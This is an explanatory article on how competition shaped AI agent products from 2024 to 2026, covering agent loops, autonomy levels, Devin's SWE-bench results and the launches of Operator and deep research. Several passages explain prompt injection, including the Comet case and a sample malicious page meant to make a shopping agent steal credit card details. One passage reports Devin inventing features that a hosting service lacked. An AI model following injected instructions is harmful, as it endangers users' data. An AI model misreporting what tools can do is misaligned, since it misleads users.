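# The competition among AI developers to ship more autonomous agents, 2024 to 2026

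## What an agent product is and what "more autonomous" means

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on a computer or an online service. Between 2024 and 2026, the large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and many startups turned agents from research demonstrations into products. They competed to make agents that could work longer with less supervision. In March 2024, the startup Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Dots as agents that keep working on a user's projects after the user has closed the chat.

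Sellers call nearly all of this "autonomy". The word means how much an agent does without human direction or approval, and doesn't imply an independent will. Even in this sense it covers several different things, and treating them as one quickly leads to mistakes about whether competition made agents more autonomous.

### From chat assistant to agent

A chat assistant takes a message and returns text. A programmer who pastes broken code into the chat may get a good fix, but then has to copy it into the file, run the tests and report the result back. With an agent, software does these steps.

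*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to a language model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command and report the output. The software carries out any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

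The model, then, only produces text. The rest of the product is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model and the harness can come from different companies. Codex users can connect its harness to any model service that supports the same interface, and many companies that sell agents have no model of their own. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 agent products and found that nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A company can therefore compete on the harness alone, and it can make a product more autonomous without changing the model.

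Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file.

1. The model calls for the test command. The harness runs it and returns three failures.
2. The model calls for the contents of auth.ts and of the file that tests it, and the harness returns both.
3. The model calls for an edit to auth.ts and then for the tests again. All three pass.
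4. The model returns a sentence reporting the fix. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses its own steps, from workflows, in which a programmer has set the steps in advance. A coding agent, for example, decides which files to open and in what order. This freedom makes agents cost more to run and means an early error can compound.

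Developers can limit the loop by capping the number of turns. A cap of two would have ended this run before the edit. They can also block particular tools. The loop then continues, but the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot go on. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of a session grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from the start. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness sends with every request.

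Because a harness that can edit files can also damage them, developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on websites, uses a hosted virtual computer whose terminal has limited network access. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin explains that the one in Codex covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

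In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in a page, file or message to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attack works because the harness feeds tool results back into the prompt, so the model receives the planted text alongside the user's request and may act on it. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, could execute the content of a malicious web page as commands. A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it does not prevent the hijacking, and it offers less protection for an agent that has to read the user's email than for a coding agent.

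### The main kinds of product

Coding agents, such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, write, edit and run software. Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs by reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. Deep research agents search the web for minutes or longer and return a cited report. A background agent takes a task, works while the user does something else, and returns a result for review. An always-on agent keeps running between requests and may start work unasked. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes these agents as running indefinitely and deciding how and when to act across many sessions.

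These labels overlap. "Coding" names a kind of work and "background" an arrangement with the user, so one product may carry both.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, it adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades agents by the role left to the user. That paper defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement.

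The paper illustrates the levels with an imaginary agent that has the same model and tools at every level and gets the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level and user's role | What happens to the request | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and offers code completions. | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
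| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any point. | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | The agent does most of the work and consults the user on preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4. Approver | The agent displays its plan without seeking comments. It contacts the user only for things like a login, an access key or a sign-off. | Devin, Manus |
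| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. | Voyager and The AI Scientist, both research systems |

OpenAI's Operator is at level 2, and its name can be confusing because the level names describe the user. Levels 3 and 4 are more similar than they look. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

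Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent can check with its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. If they are right, greater autonomy is something people choose rather than an automatic result of better models, and competitors can influence that choice.

Autonomy is hard to separate from capability in practice, as the paper's own proposal for measuring autonomy shows. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen score. The least help it needs to reach that score determines its level. This mostly measures capability, because a highly capable agent could be placed at level 5 even if its developer had built it to consult the user throughout.

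Raters also disagree about the top of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Staufer and colleagues rated some browser and business agents of late 2025 as high as level 5. Both can be true, because level 5 describes how little the user takes part. A program that sorts incoming email all day with nobody watching might qualify even if it could do little else.

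A single product can also operate at several levels. Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat at level 1 and deep research at levels 3 to 5 within the same product, and ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. They worry that users of such products may not anticipate which request will set off real actions. In Claude Code, the user can switch permission modes with a keystroke, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. These modes determine which actions run freely, which need approval and who gives it. In one mode, Claude Code only explores and proposes a plan. In another, it asks before every file edit and command. In a third, auto mode, a second piece of software does most of the reviewing and blocks risky actions instead of asking the user. Calling Claude Code "a level 4 agent" therefore means little without specifying the mode.

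### Four things that marketing calls autonomy

**Length of unattended work.** A claim that an agent "works for hours" can refer to how long the agent ran or how long the job would have taken a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports running time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* uses human time. In May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. A model estimated these task times from a small sample of individual users. The two measures can move in opposite directions, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

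**Breadth of access.** Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that at the beginning of 2026, ordinary people began letting Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, manage their calendars and read and write their files. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Feng and colleagues would call this "agency", the capacity to act, which they distinguish from autonomy. In their example, an agent that runs continuously without supervision but has only a calculator is highly autonomous, though it can do very little.

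**Freedom from approval.** Some agents show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Users can often turn these prompts off. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. Prompts can also stay on without anyone reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate, and recommends checking how quickly reviewers approve actions and how often they reject them.

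Agents differ in how far they can start work without being asked. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts agent loops by what the user hands over: checking the work, deciding when to stop, triggering the start, or writing the prompt itself. An agent that checks a proposed code change every five minutes and fixes whatever fails starts on a schedule, but a person chose its task. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a research agent that chooses its own tasks once its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. During that time it may only inspect, report, build tools and do reversible maintenance, and its policy rules out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

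An agent can therefore be highly autonomous in one of these respects but not in another. Dots, for example, have wide access and keep working when the user is away, but still request approval before sensitive actions. A claim that one agent is more autonomous than another is incomplete unless it specifies in which respect.

### Competition or capability

Competition could have changed what developers train models to do, when they release agent products, and how much an agent may do by default without asking. Improvements in the models could also explain each of these changes. A better model handles longer jobs with fewer mistakes, so a company with no rivals might still have trained for those jobs, released the product, and let the agent do more without asking.

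OpenAI offers a version of this explanation for Codex, writing that users moved to harder tasks as the agent got better at long independent work. Anthropic's figures are evidence against capability being the whole explanation, because the longest stretches of work grew smoothly across releases instead of jumping with each new model. The argument is good but not conclusive, since the chart shows seven-day averages, which would smooth out a jump, as would users taking up new models gradually. More importantly, competition doesn't necessarily explain whatever capability leaves unexplained. Anthropic suggests growing trust among users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

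So the claim that competition drove a decision needs positive evidence. The best would be a record from the time in which the decision-makers name a rival as their reason. Loosened permissions on a model a company already sells are also informative, because a new model can't explain the change, though better safeguards might. It would be some evidence if a company cut its planned tests short just after a competitor's launch, or if a company with similar models and less to lose from waiting did wait.

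Release dates alone are weak evidence that one product was a response to another. Developers can reach similar capabilities at about the same time, and a product planned for months can launch the day after a competitor's. The headline that called Dots an "answer" to Muse, Meta's agent, shows that a journalist saw the two as rivals, but not why OpenAI built Dots or chose that week to release it.

Such evidence is more informative for some of the three questions than for others. Training happens inside companies, so outsiders mostly have to infer its aims from what the companies publish and how the models behave. Release dates are public, but the reasons for them are usually less so. Permission defaults are the easiest to observe. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action; in more recent versions, terminal sessions start in auto mode. That change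 is equally compatible with pressure from rivals and with a safeguard that had become good enough to rely on.

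## Devin and the first agents sold as software engineers, March to October 2024

Before Devin, most programmers who used AI used code completion. In a tool such as GitHub Copilot, a model suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them, so a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds. In spring 2023, hobbyists tried to remove the person from the process. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs, had a language model split a goal into tasks and then fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt. The programs drew a lot of attention but rarely finished anything substantial. They tended to repeat steps or drift from the goal, and they had no reliable way to check whether a step had worked.

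Software work does offer such a check, because an agent can run the code and choose its next step from the result. *The Making of Devin* (Wu, 2024), a talk by Cognition's chief executive, describes this as the practical way for a person or an agent to find a bug among several thousand files.

### The launch

Cognition started work in November 2023, in a shared house in Burlingame, California, and announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described it as "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandbox. It planned its work, then reported progress and took comments as it went. Short videos showed it building and deploying a website, fixing bugs in open-source projects, fine-tuning a language model, and doing a job from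 Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers.

On its blog, Cognition also called Devin the world's first "fully autonomous" AI software engineer. Few people could check this because would-be users had to join a waiting list, and ETCentric's *Startup Cognition Launches AI Software Coding Engine Devin* noted that the company had not yet allowed independent testing. Some developers with early access vouched for the product. According to LeadDev, Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, said the examples in the video weren't just cherry-picked. But Cognition also thanked him as a supporter in the funding paragraph of its announcement.

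At the end of March, Fortune (2024) reported that Cognition had raised $21 million at a $350 million valuation, turned down offers at $1 billion, and was seeking a $2 billion valuation, all with no real revenue. The venture firm Founders Fund then led a $175 million investment at $2 billion, according to Clark's *Six-Month-Old AI Coding Startup Valued at $2 Billion by Founders Fund*. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $400M+ at $10.2B valuation* (2025) put Cognition's annualised recurring revenue in September 2024 at $1 million, which means investors had valued the company at about 2,000 times that figure.

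Devin didn't go on general sale until December 2024, at around $500 a month. Four months later, Cognition's *Devin 2.0* (2025) announced a plan starting at $20.

### SWE-bench and the 13.86% score

The easiest claim to check in the launch was a score on SWE-bench, a test that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) had published five months earlier. They built it from real repairs to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Users report bugs or request features as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests".

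1. The researchers take a pull request that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They keep it only if at least one test failed before the repair and passed after it. About 90,000 pull requests yielded 2,294 problems.
2. The system under test receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the repository as it stood before the repair. An average repository has 438,000 lines of code.
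3. The system returns a patch, a file listing which lines to add and remove. The original programmers' patches changed 33 lines on average.
4. The evaluator applies the patch and runs tests that the system has not seen. Some check the repair itself. Others, typically about 50, check that the rest of the software still works.
5. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes.

SWE-bench gives no partial credit. One task was to add a new option to all the dataset loaders in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Devin added it to several but missed two, so it got no credit. The tests can also be unfair. For an issue in Django, a web framework, the hidden test required an error message whose exact wording no one could have guessed from the issue. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, includes both examples and covers the product's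 failures fairly openly.

Cognition ran Devin on 570 of the problems, a randomly chosen quarter, with a limit of 45 minutes each. Devin resolved 79, or 13.86%. The sampling error is roughly three percentage points either way, much too small to explain the gap between Devin and the earlier systems.

| System | What it had to work with | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Files picked by search software | 1.31% |
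| Claude 2 | Files picked by search software | 1.96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Files picked by search software | 3.79% |
| Claude 2 | The files that needed editing | 4.80% |
| Devin | The whole repository, and a computer to run it on | 13.86% (of 570) |
| Devin | The same, plus the hidden tests | 23% (of 100) |

The gap is harder to interpret. The earlier systems were models without a harness, which received some text and wrote a patch but couldn't open another file or run anything. The search software was also poor, and at one setting it found none of the right files for almost half the problems. Cognition acknowledged that neither kind of baseline was strictly comparable and used the higher one, 4.80%, in its chart.

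Much of Devin's advantage probably came from the harness. VentureBeat reports that Devin had run on OpenAI's GPT-4 models from the start, and GPT-4 Turbo alone resolved barely 1% of issues. Cognition found that 72% of Devin's successful runs took more than ten minutes, which it took as a sign that repeated attempts helped. In one successful run, Devin followed a mistaken suggestion in the issue, ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected its edit. The harness may not explain everything, since Wu has also credited reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted toward behaviour that scores well. But if the harness accounted for most of the advantage, any startup with access to GPT-4 could have attempted something similar.

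Devin's score of 13.86% was a large advance in March 2024, but it meant that an agent billed as a "fully autonomous" engineer failed about six out of seven tasks. By December 2026 the strongest models had largely solved many benchmarks that were still hard in 2025, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The Upwork video

The Upwork demonstration drew the heaviest criticism. In April 2024, Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video that went through Cognition's footage step by step. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises the objections.

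The client had asked for detailed instructions for running existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the job post, leaving out the request for instructions, and told it to work out the rest. Devin wrote code and a report instead of instructions. The video showed it finding and fixing an error in a file that it had created itself. The person who had posted the job also made a video pointing out mistakes.

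Brown did the requested job in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours failing to do it, according to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*. This comparison is a bit harsh on Devin, because six hours of unattended computing could still be cheaper than half an hour of an engineer's time. The more serious problem is that Devin didn't produce what the client had asked for. Cognition's announcement fairly described the footage as Devin writing and debugging code to run a vision model, but introduced it by claiming that Devin could do real Upwork jobs.

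The press had reported talks at a $2 billion valuation in March, before Brown's video. The deal that followed is therefore better evidence of what the launch was worth to Cognition than of how investors reacted to the criticism, although Clark writes that the money came even after Cognition "appeared to flub its product launch".

### What users found

Detailed independent trials of Devin began only once outsiders could use it. An engineer at Liquid AI subscribed on the first day of general sale and gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one complete success, on the simplest task, and one partial success, for $212 in usage credits.

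The research lab Answer.AI tested Devin on 20 tasks over a month and described each one in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three tasks and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

| Type of task | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

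The testers couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Devin's lack of successes in nine attempts on existing code, shown in their table, suggests a possible pattern, but with so few attempts it could easily be chance. Several of those nine involved nbdev, an uncommon way of writing software in notebooks, so a team with more conventional code might have done better.

Devin's first job for the team went well. It copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, reading the documentation itself and guiding the user through the account settings. The job took about an hour, including a few minutes of the user's time. When Devin failed, it could waste a lot of time because it didn't stop. Asked to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support, it tried for more than a day and invented features that the service didn't have. One tester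 spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. The team preferred Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, because the developer steers at each step and can catch mistakes early. Autonomy made Devin's unreliability a bigger problem, since one mistake could waste a day, compared with seconds for a mistake in code completion.

Answer.AI's success rate of 15% is very close to Devin's score on SWE-bench. This is partly a coincidence because the tasks were so different, but anyone who relied on the benchmark rather than the slogan would have had roughly the right expectations. Both trials appeared at least nine months after the launch, so the testers presumably used a better version of Devin than the one in the videos.

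One tester, the Liquid AI engineer, came to see Devin more favorably, at least partly. By April 2025 the engineer was also paying for a personal subscription, and *Thoughts on Devin after four months* compares Devin to having three to five interns per engineer. In the same post, the engineer complained that AI tools still failed when a task became slightly more complex. Devin may have improved in those months, or the engineer may have learned which tasks to give it.

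Cognition had not replied to ITPro's request for comment when the magazine published its article on the trials. The company's published advice to users was much more modest than the launch. It recommended starting with simple bugs, choosing tasks that users knew how to do themselves, explaining how to test the result, and splitting large jobs into pieces of under three hours. Wu had already been similarly modest in a June 2024 talk, calling Devins "enthusiastic interns" that make mistakes and ask questions. In the examples Wu showed, people corrected Devin's work in several rounds, and a person approved the code before it went into the product.

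Wu went further in a later interview, Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*. Wu said that before the current generation of models, an agent's results varied too much and got worse over long sessions, and "it just wasn't reliable enough to trust autonomously". Anthropic supplies models to Cognition and published the interview as marketing, so both companies had reason to stress the improvement. Still, the account comes from the chief executive of the company that sold "fully autonomous" software engineering in 2024, and it agrees with what the testers found.

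### What rivals could take from it

The commercial lesson of Devin was that a company could advertise autonomy before its product was reliable and still attract attention and capital. Cognition had a waiting list, a benchmark score and some videos, and within about two months of announcing Devin it was worth $2 billion. The order of events suggests that rivals drew this lesson, though they did not say so. Some of them clearly defined themselves against Devin. An open-source project took the name OpenDevin, and in August 2024 the startup Cosine launched Genie, its own AI software engineer, which headlines described as overtaking Devin.

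Rivals could also have seen Devin as a reason for caution. Analytics India Magazine argued later in 2024 that restricted access was holding Devin back while other coding tools gained users, and that the "software engineer" label may have raised unrealistic expectations. SiliconANGLE (2025) judged that adoption had stalled by April 2025, and blamed Devin's bugs, its price and the many similar products released since, including a more autonomous GitHub Copilot.

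Devin probably didn't cause those products to exist. SWE-bench had given every developer the same public target months before, and the paper introducing it had already said that solving such issues called for models that could interact with a running environment. Other companies could pay to use the same GPT-4, so someone would very likely have built a coding agent in 2024 even if Cognition hadn't. Competition had more influence on when such agents appeared in public and what their makers called them. A startup with no revenue and no established product had little to lose by announcing early, and calling Devin an "AI software engineer" was a much better pitch than saying it resolved one issue in seven.

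## Agents that use computers and write research reports, October 2024 to July 2025

Cognition had aimed Devin at programmers. From October 2024, the large AI developers released agents for everyone else. Computer-use agents could fill in forms or order groceries, and deep research agents could research a subject and write a report on it.

| Date | Product | Who could use it at launch | Price or limit |
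|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Developers, as a public beta | Normal charges per token |
| 11 December 2024 | Google's Project Mariner | Selected testers | Not on sale |
| 11 December 2024 | Google's Gemini Deep Research | Gemini Advanced subscribers | $20 a month |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US | $200 a month |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | ChatGPT Pro subscribers | $200 a month, for up to 100 queries |
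| 14 February 2025 | Perplexity Deep Research | Anyone | Free for up to five queries a day |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI's DeepSearch | X Premium+ subscribers | $40 a month |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | 400 messages a month on Pro, 40 on the others |

The startup Butterfly Effect also released Manus, a general-purpose agent, in March 2025, and open-source developers soon copied both Manus and deep research.

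### How an agent operates a computer

Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a program's makers provide for other software. Many websites and programs have no such interface, or only a limited one. A computer-use agent gets around this by working from the screen. It runs in the same loop as a coding agent, except that the tool calls are mouse and keyboard actions and the results are pictures. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* and OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describe much the same cycle. For an agent adding bananas to a grocery order, it might go like this:

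1. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the prompt, which already holds the user's request and the earlier screenshots.
2. The model reasons in text about what the screen shows and what should come next. Here, it needs the shop's search box.
3. The model chooses an action, such as a click, and the coordinates for it. Claude does this by counting how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move.
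4. The harness carries out the click on a real or virtual computer.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot, which shows whether the click worked. The cycle repeats until the model judges that the order is complete or that it needs the user.

Anthropic trained Claude to use computers on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during training. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers had expected. If that holds generally, a lab with a strong model could add computer use without extensive specialised training. However, Anthropic also reports a great deal of trial and error before the breakthrough.

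Claude was still clumsy at using computers. It couldn't yet drag or zoom, and because it saw the screen as a series of still images, it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between two of them. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost all the footage. In another, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Every click also required another call to the model, which took time and money. Developers pay by the token, a small chunk of text, and *Claude Controls Computers* notes that the computer-use commands could add up to 1,200 tokens and ran repeatedly until the task was done.

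Anthropic was selling a component for developers to build with. Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers had to supply the computer themselves. OpenAI's Operator was a finished product in which a subscriber typed a request and the agent carried it out in a browser that OpenAI hosted.

### OSWorld, WebArena and WebVoyager

When OpenAI launched Operator, it published the agent's scores on three benchmarks. OSWorld tests whether an agent can control a full operating system, such as Windows, macOS or Ubuntu. One task is to download the remaining lecture slides of a Python course into an open folder without changing the file names. WebArena uses imitation websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum, which the testers run themselves. WebVoyager uses live websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps, and most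 of its tasks are fairly simple.

| Benchmark | Operator's model | Best earlier agent working through the screen | Best earlier specialised web agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

OpenAI called these results a new state of the art, which is a bit generous for the two web benchmarks, since Operator's model tied with the best specialised web agent on one and beat it by one point on the other. But a general method, which should work on any software with a screen, had now caught up with methods built for web pages. The jump on OSWorld was real progress, though the model still failed more than 60% of the tasks.

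Scores on OSWorld also depend on how many steps the agent is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Claude scored 14.9% initially and 22.0% when allowed more steps. OpenAI found the same pattern with its own model, so comparing two agents requires similar step limits.

The prompt in OpenAI's published OSWorld example gave the agent full authority to act and included the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." The agent OpenAI sold did ask for confirmation, so at least on that task, the benchmark measured a more autonomous agent than the one customers could use.

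These scores are now out of date. Claude scored 72.5% on OSWorld in early 2026, about the same as the human score, according to Gaugr, a software vendor's blog. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had bought Vercept, a startup, to improve Claude's computer use (Anthropic, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* describes a customer demonstration later that year in which OpenAI's Astra model quickly operated several desktop applications.

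### Delegation with interruptions

In the video announcing Operator, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents as systems that work for people independently: "You give them a task and they go off and do it" (transcribed in Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator's rules were much more cautious, requiring it to involve the user in situations set out in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Its successor, ChatGPT agent, kept nearly the same rules (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025).

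| Situation | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Asks the user to take over the browser | The same |
| Placing an order | Asks for approval | The same |
| Sending an email | Asks for approval, and requires the user to watch while it is on an email site | Requires the user to watch |
| Bank transfers | Declines | Declines |

Operator also had the user take over the browser to enter payment details and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. It declined to make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant.

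OpenAI trained the model to ask before acting, but a trained model can still fail to ask. A harness that blocked every purchase until the user clicked a button would not depend on the model asking. OpenAI did add some controls outside the model, including a list of blocked websites and a second model that could pause the task if something on the screen looked suspicious.

Futurism argued that the confirmations undercut the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf, because they implied that the user had to check its work before giving it any real power. This seems only half right, since approving a full shopping basket takes a few seconds and the user still avoids filling it. The larger problem was that users couldn't safely ignore the agent between approvals. One early user quoted by Futurism found Operator "simply too slow" and complained that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed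 to. Such a user would have wanted it to interrupt more often, and at better moments.

OpenAI tested Operator on several requests, ten times each, and published the results. The agent succeeded every time at entering a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist and at making a Spotify playlist of popular songs from the 1990s. It found a suitable townhouse in Seattle only three times. It also found a wheelchair-accessible concert hall in London with parking only three times, but succeeded eight times when the prompt gave an exact finishing time and told it to check the site's filters.

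Google's agent also needed supervision. Project Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the browser tab that the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before purchases, according to *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024). Engadget noted in *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* that the agent took close to 12 minutes to find contact details for four companies in Google's own demonstration. Mariner had nevertheless scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, which suggests that the benchmark was a poor measure of whether an agent would save people time.

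### Why Operator came three months after Claude

OpenAI released Operator three months and a day after Anthropic released computer use. Reports from the time describe OpenAI as holding back, which suggests that Operator was not a hurried reply, although Willison thought its interface looked very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration.

In early January 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had delayed its agent because of prompt injection. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* repeats the report's example of a malicious page that tells an agent shopping online to log in to the user's email and steal credit card details. Some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude in releasing an agent while acknowledging this risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent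 "Operator" for January launch* (2024, updated January 2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said that OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for doing the same.

The two companies divided the responsibility differently. OpenAI built confirmations into its product. Anthropic advises developers to have a person confirm consequential steps and to keep Claude away from sensitive data, but leaves them to arrange both. Anthropic justified its early release by arguing that problems would be safer to work through while models were still fairly weak.

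The delay is less clear than the January headlines suggested. In mid-November 2024, The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's executives had told staff to expect Operator in January as a research preview, which is when and how it launched. So if concern about prompt injection pushed the date back, this had probably happened by mid-November, within about three weeks of Anthropic's launch. API access for developers did slip. Bloomberg's sources expected it at the same time as Operator, but at launch OpenAI promised it only "soon". This fits the safety explanation well, since developers using the API would have built their own products with their own safeguards or none, but it also fits an ordinary engineering delay.

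The safety explanation reflects well on OpenAI and came at least partly from people who worked there. OpenAI also had to build a hosted browser and a consumer product, work that Anthropic could leave to its customers, and this could have taken the three months. OpenAI may also have spent the time improving the model, which scored far higher on OSWorld than Claude had.

OpenAI trained the model to ignore injected instructions, and in an early internal test the model recognised every attack except one. But OpenAI hadn't solved prompt injection by January 2025, and in December 2025 it said it might never fully solve it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). So at some point OpenAI decided that partial defences were good enough for a limited release. Rivals' products may have influenced that decision. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator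 agent to help users automate tasks* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all announced agents by then, though all of them were still previews or experiments. None of these accounts quotes anyone at OpenAI giving a competitor as the reason to go ahead.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's launch did not force OpenAI to follow at once. Zaremba's remark suggests that OpenAI waited because it expected to take more blame than Anthropic for the same mistake. Cognition had less to lose by rushing when it announced Devin, because it had no established product.

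### How a deep research agent works

Google released the first deep research product and described its design in *Gemini Deep Research*. The system first divides the user's question into smaller tasks. Citron (2024) explained at the launch, in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, that the user can revise this plan and must approve it before the search starts. The model then decides which tasks can run at the same time and which depend on earlier results. It searches, opens pages, and chooses the next search based on gaps and contradictions in what it has collected. Once it decides it has enough information, it writes a report with links to its sources, then criticises and revises the draft, sometimes more than once.

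A run involves many model calls over several minutes, and any of them can fail. Google built software that records the state of the work, so the agent doesn't have to start over when one does. This also lets users turn off their computer and return later for the report.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a version of its o3 model on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) includes the agent's working notes for a question from GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that call for browsing and tool use. The agent had to find the one article in the 2012 conference proceedings in the journal *Scientific Reports* that didn't mention plasmons, and name the nano-compound that article was about.

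The agent began with a broad search for nanoparticles and followed a false lead about carbon particles in caramel. A search result then showed that the journal had a separate category for conference proceedings. When the agent had trouble with a page, it considered looking for a saved copy. It eventually identified four articles from the proceedings, set aside those about plasmons, and looked up the conference for further clues. OpenAI hid the final answer to protect the benchmark. The agent's ability to change course is its main difference from an ordinary search engine, where the user has to notice the false lead and think of the next query.

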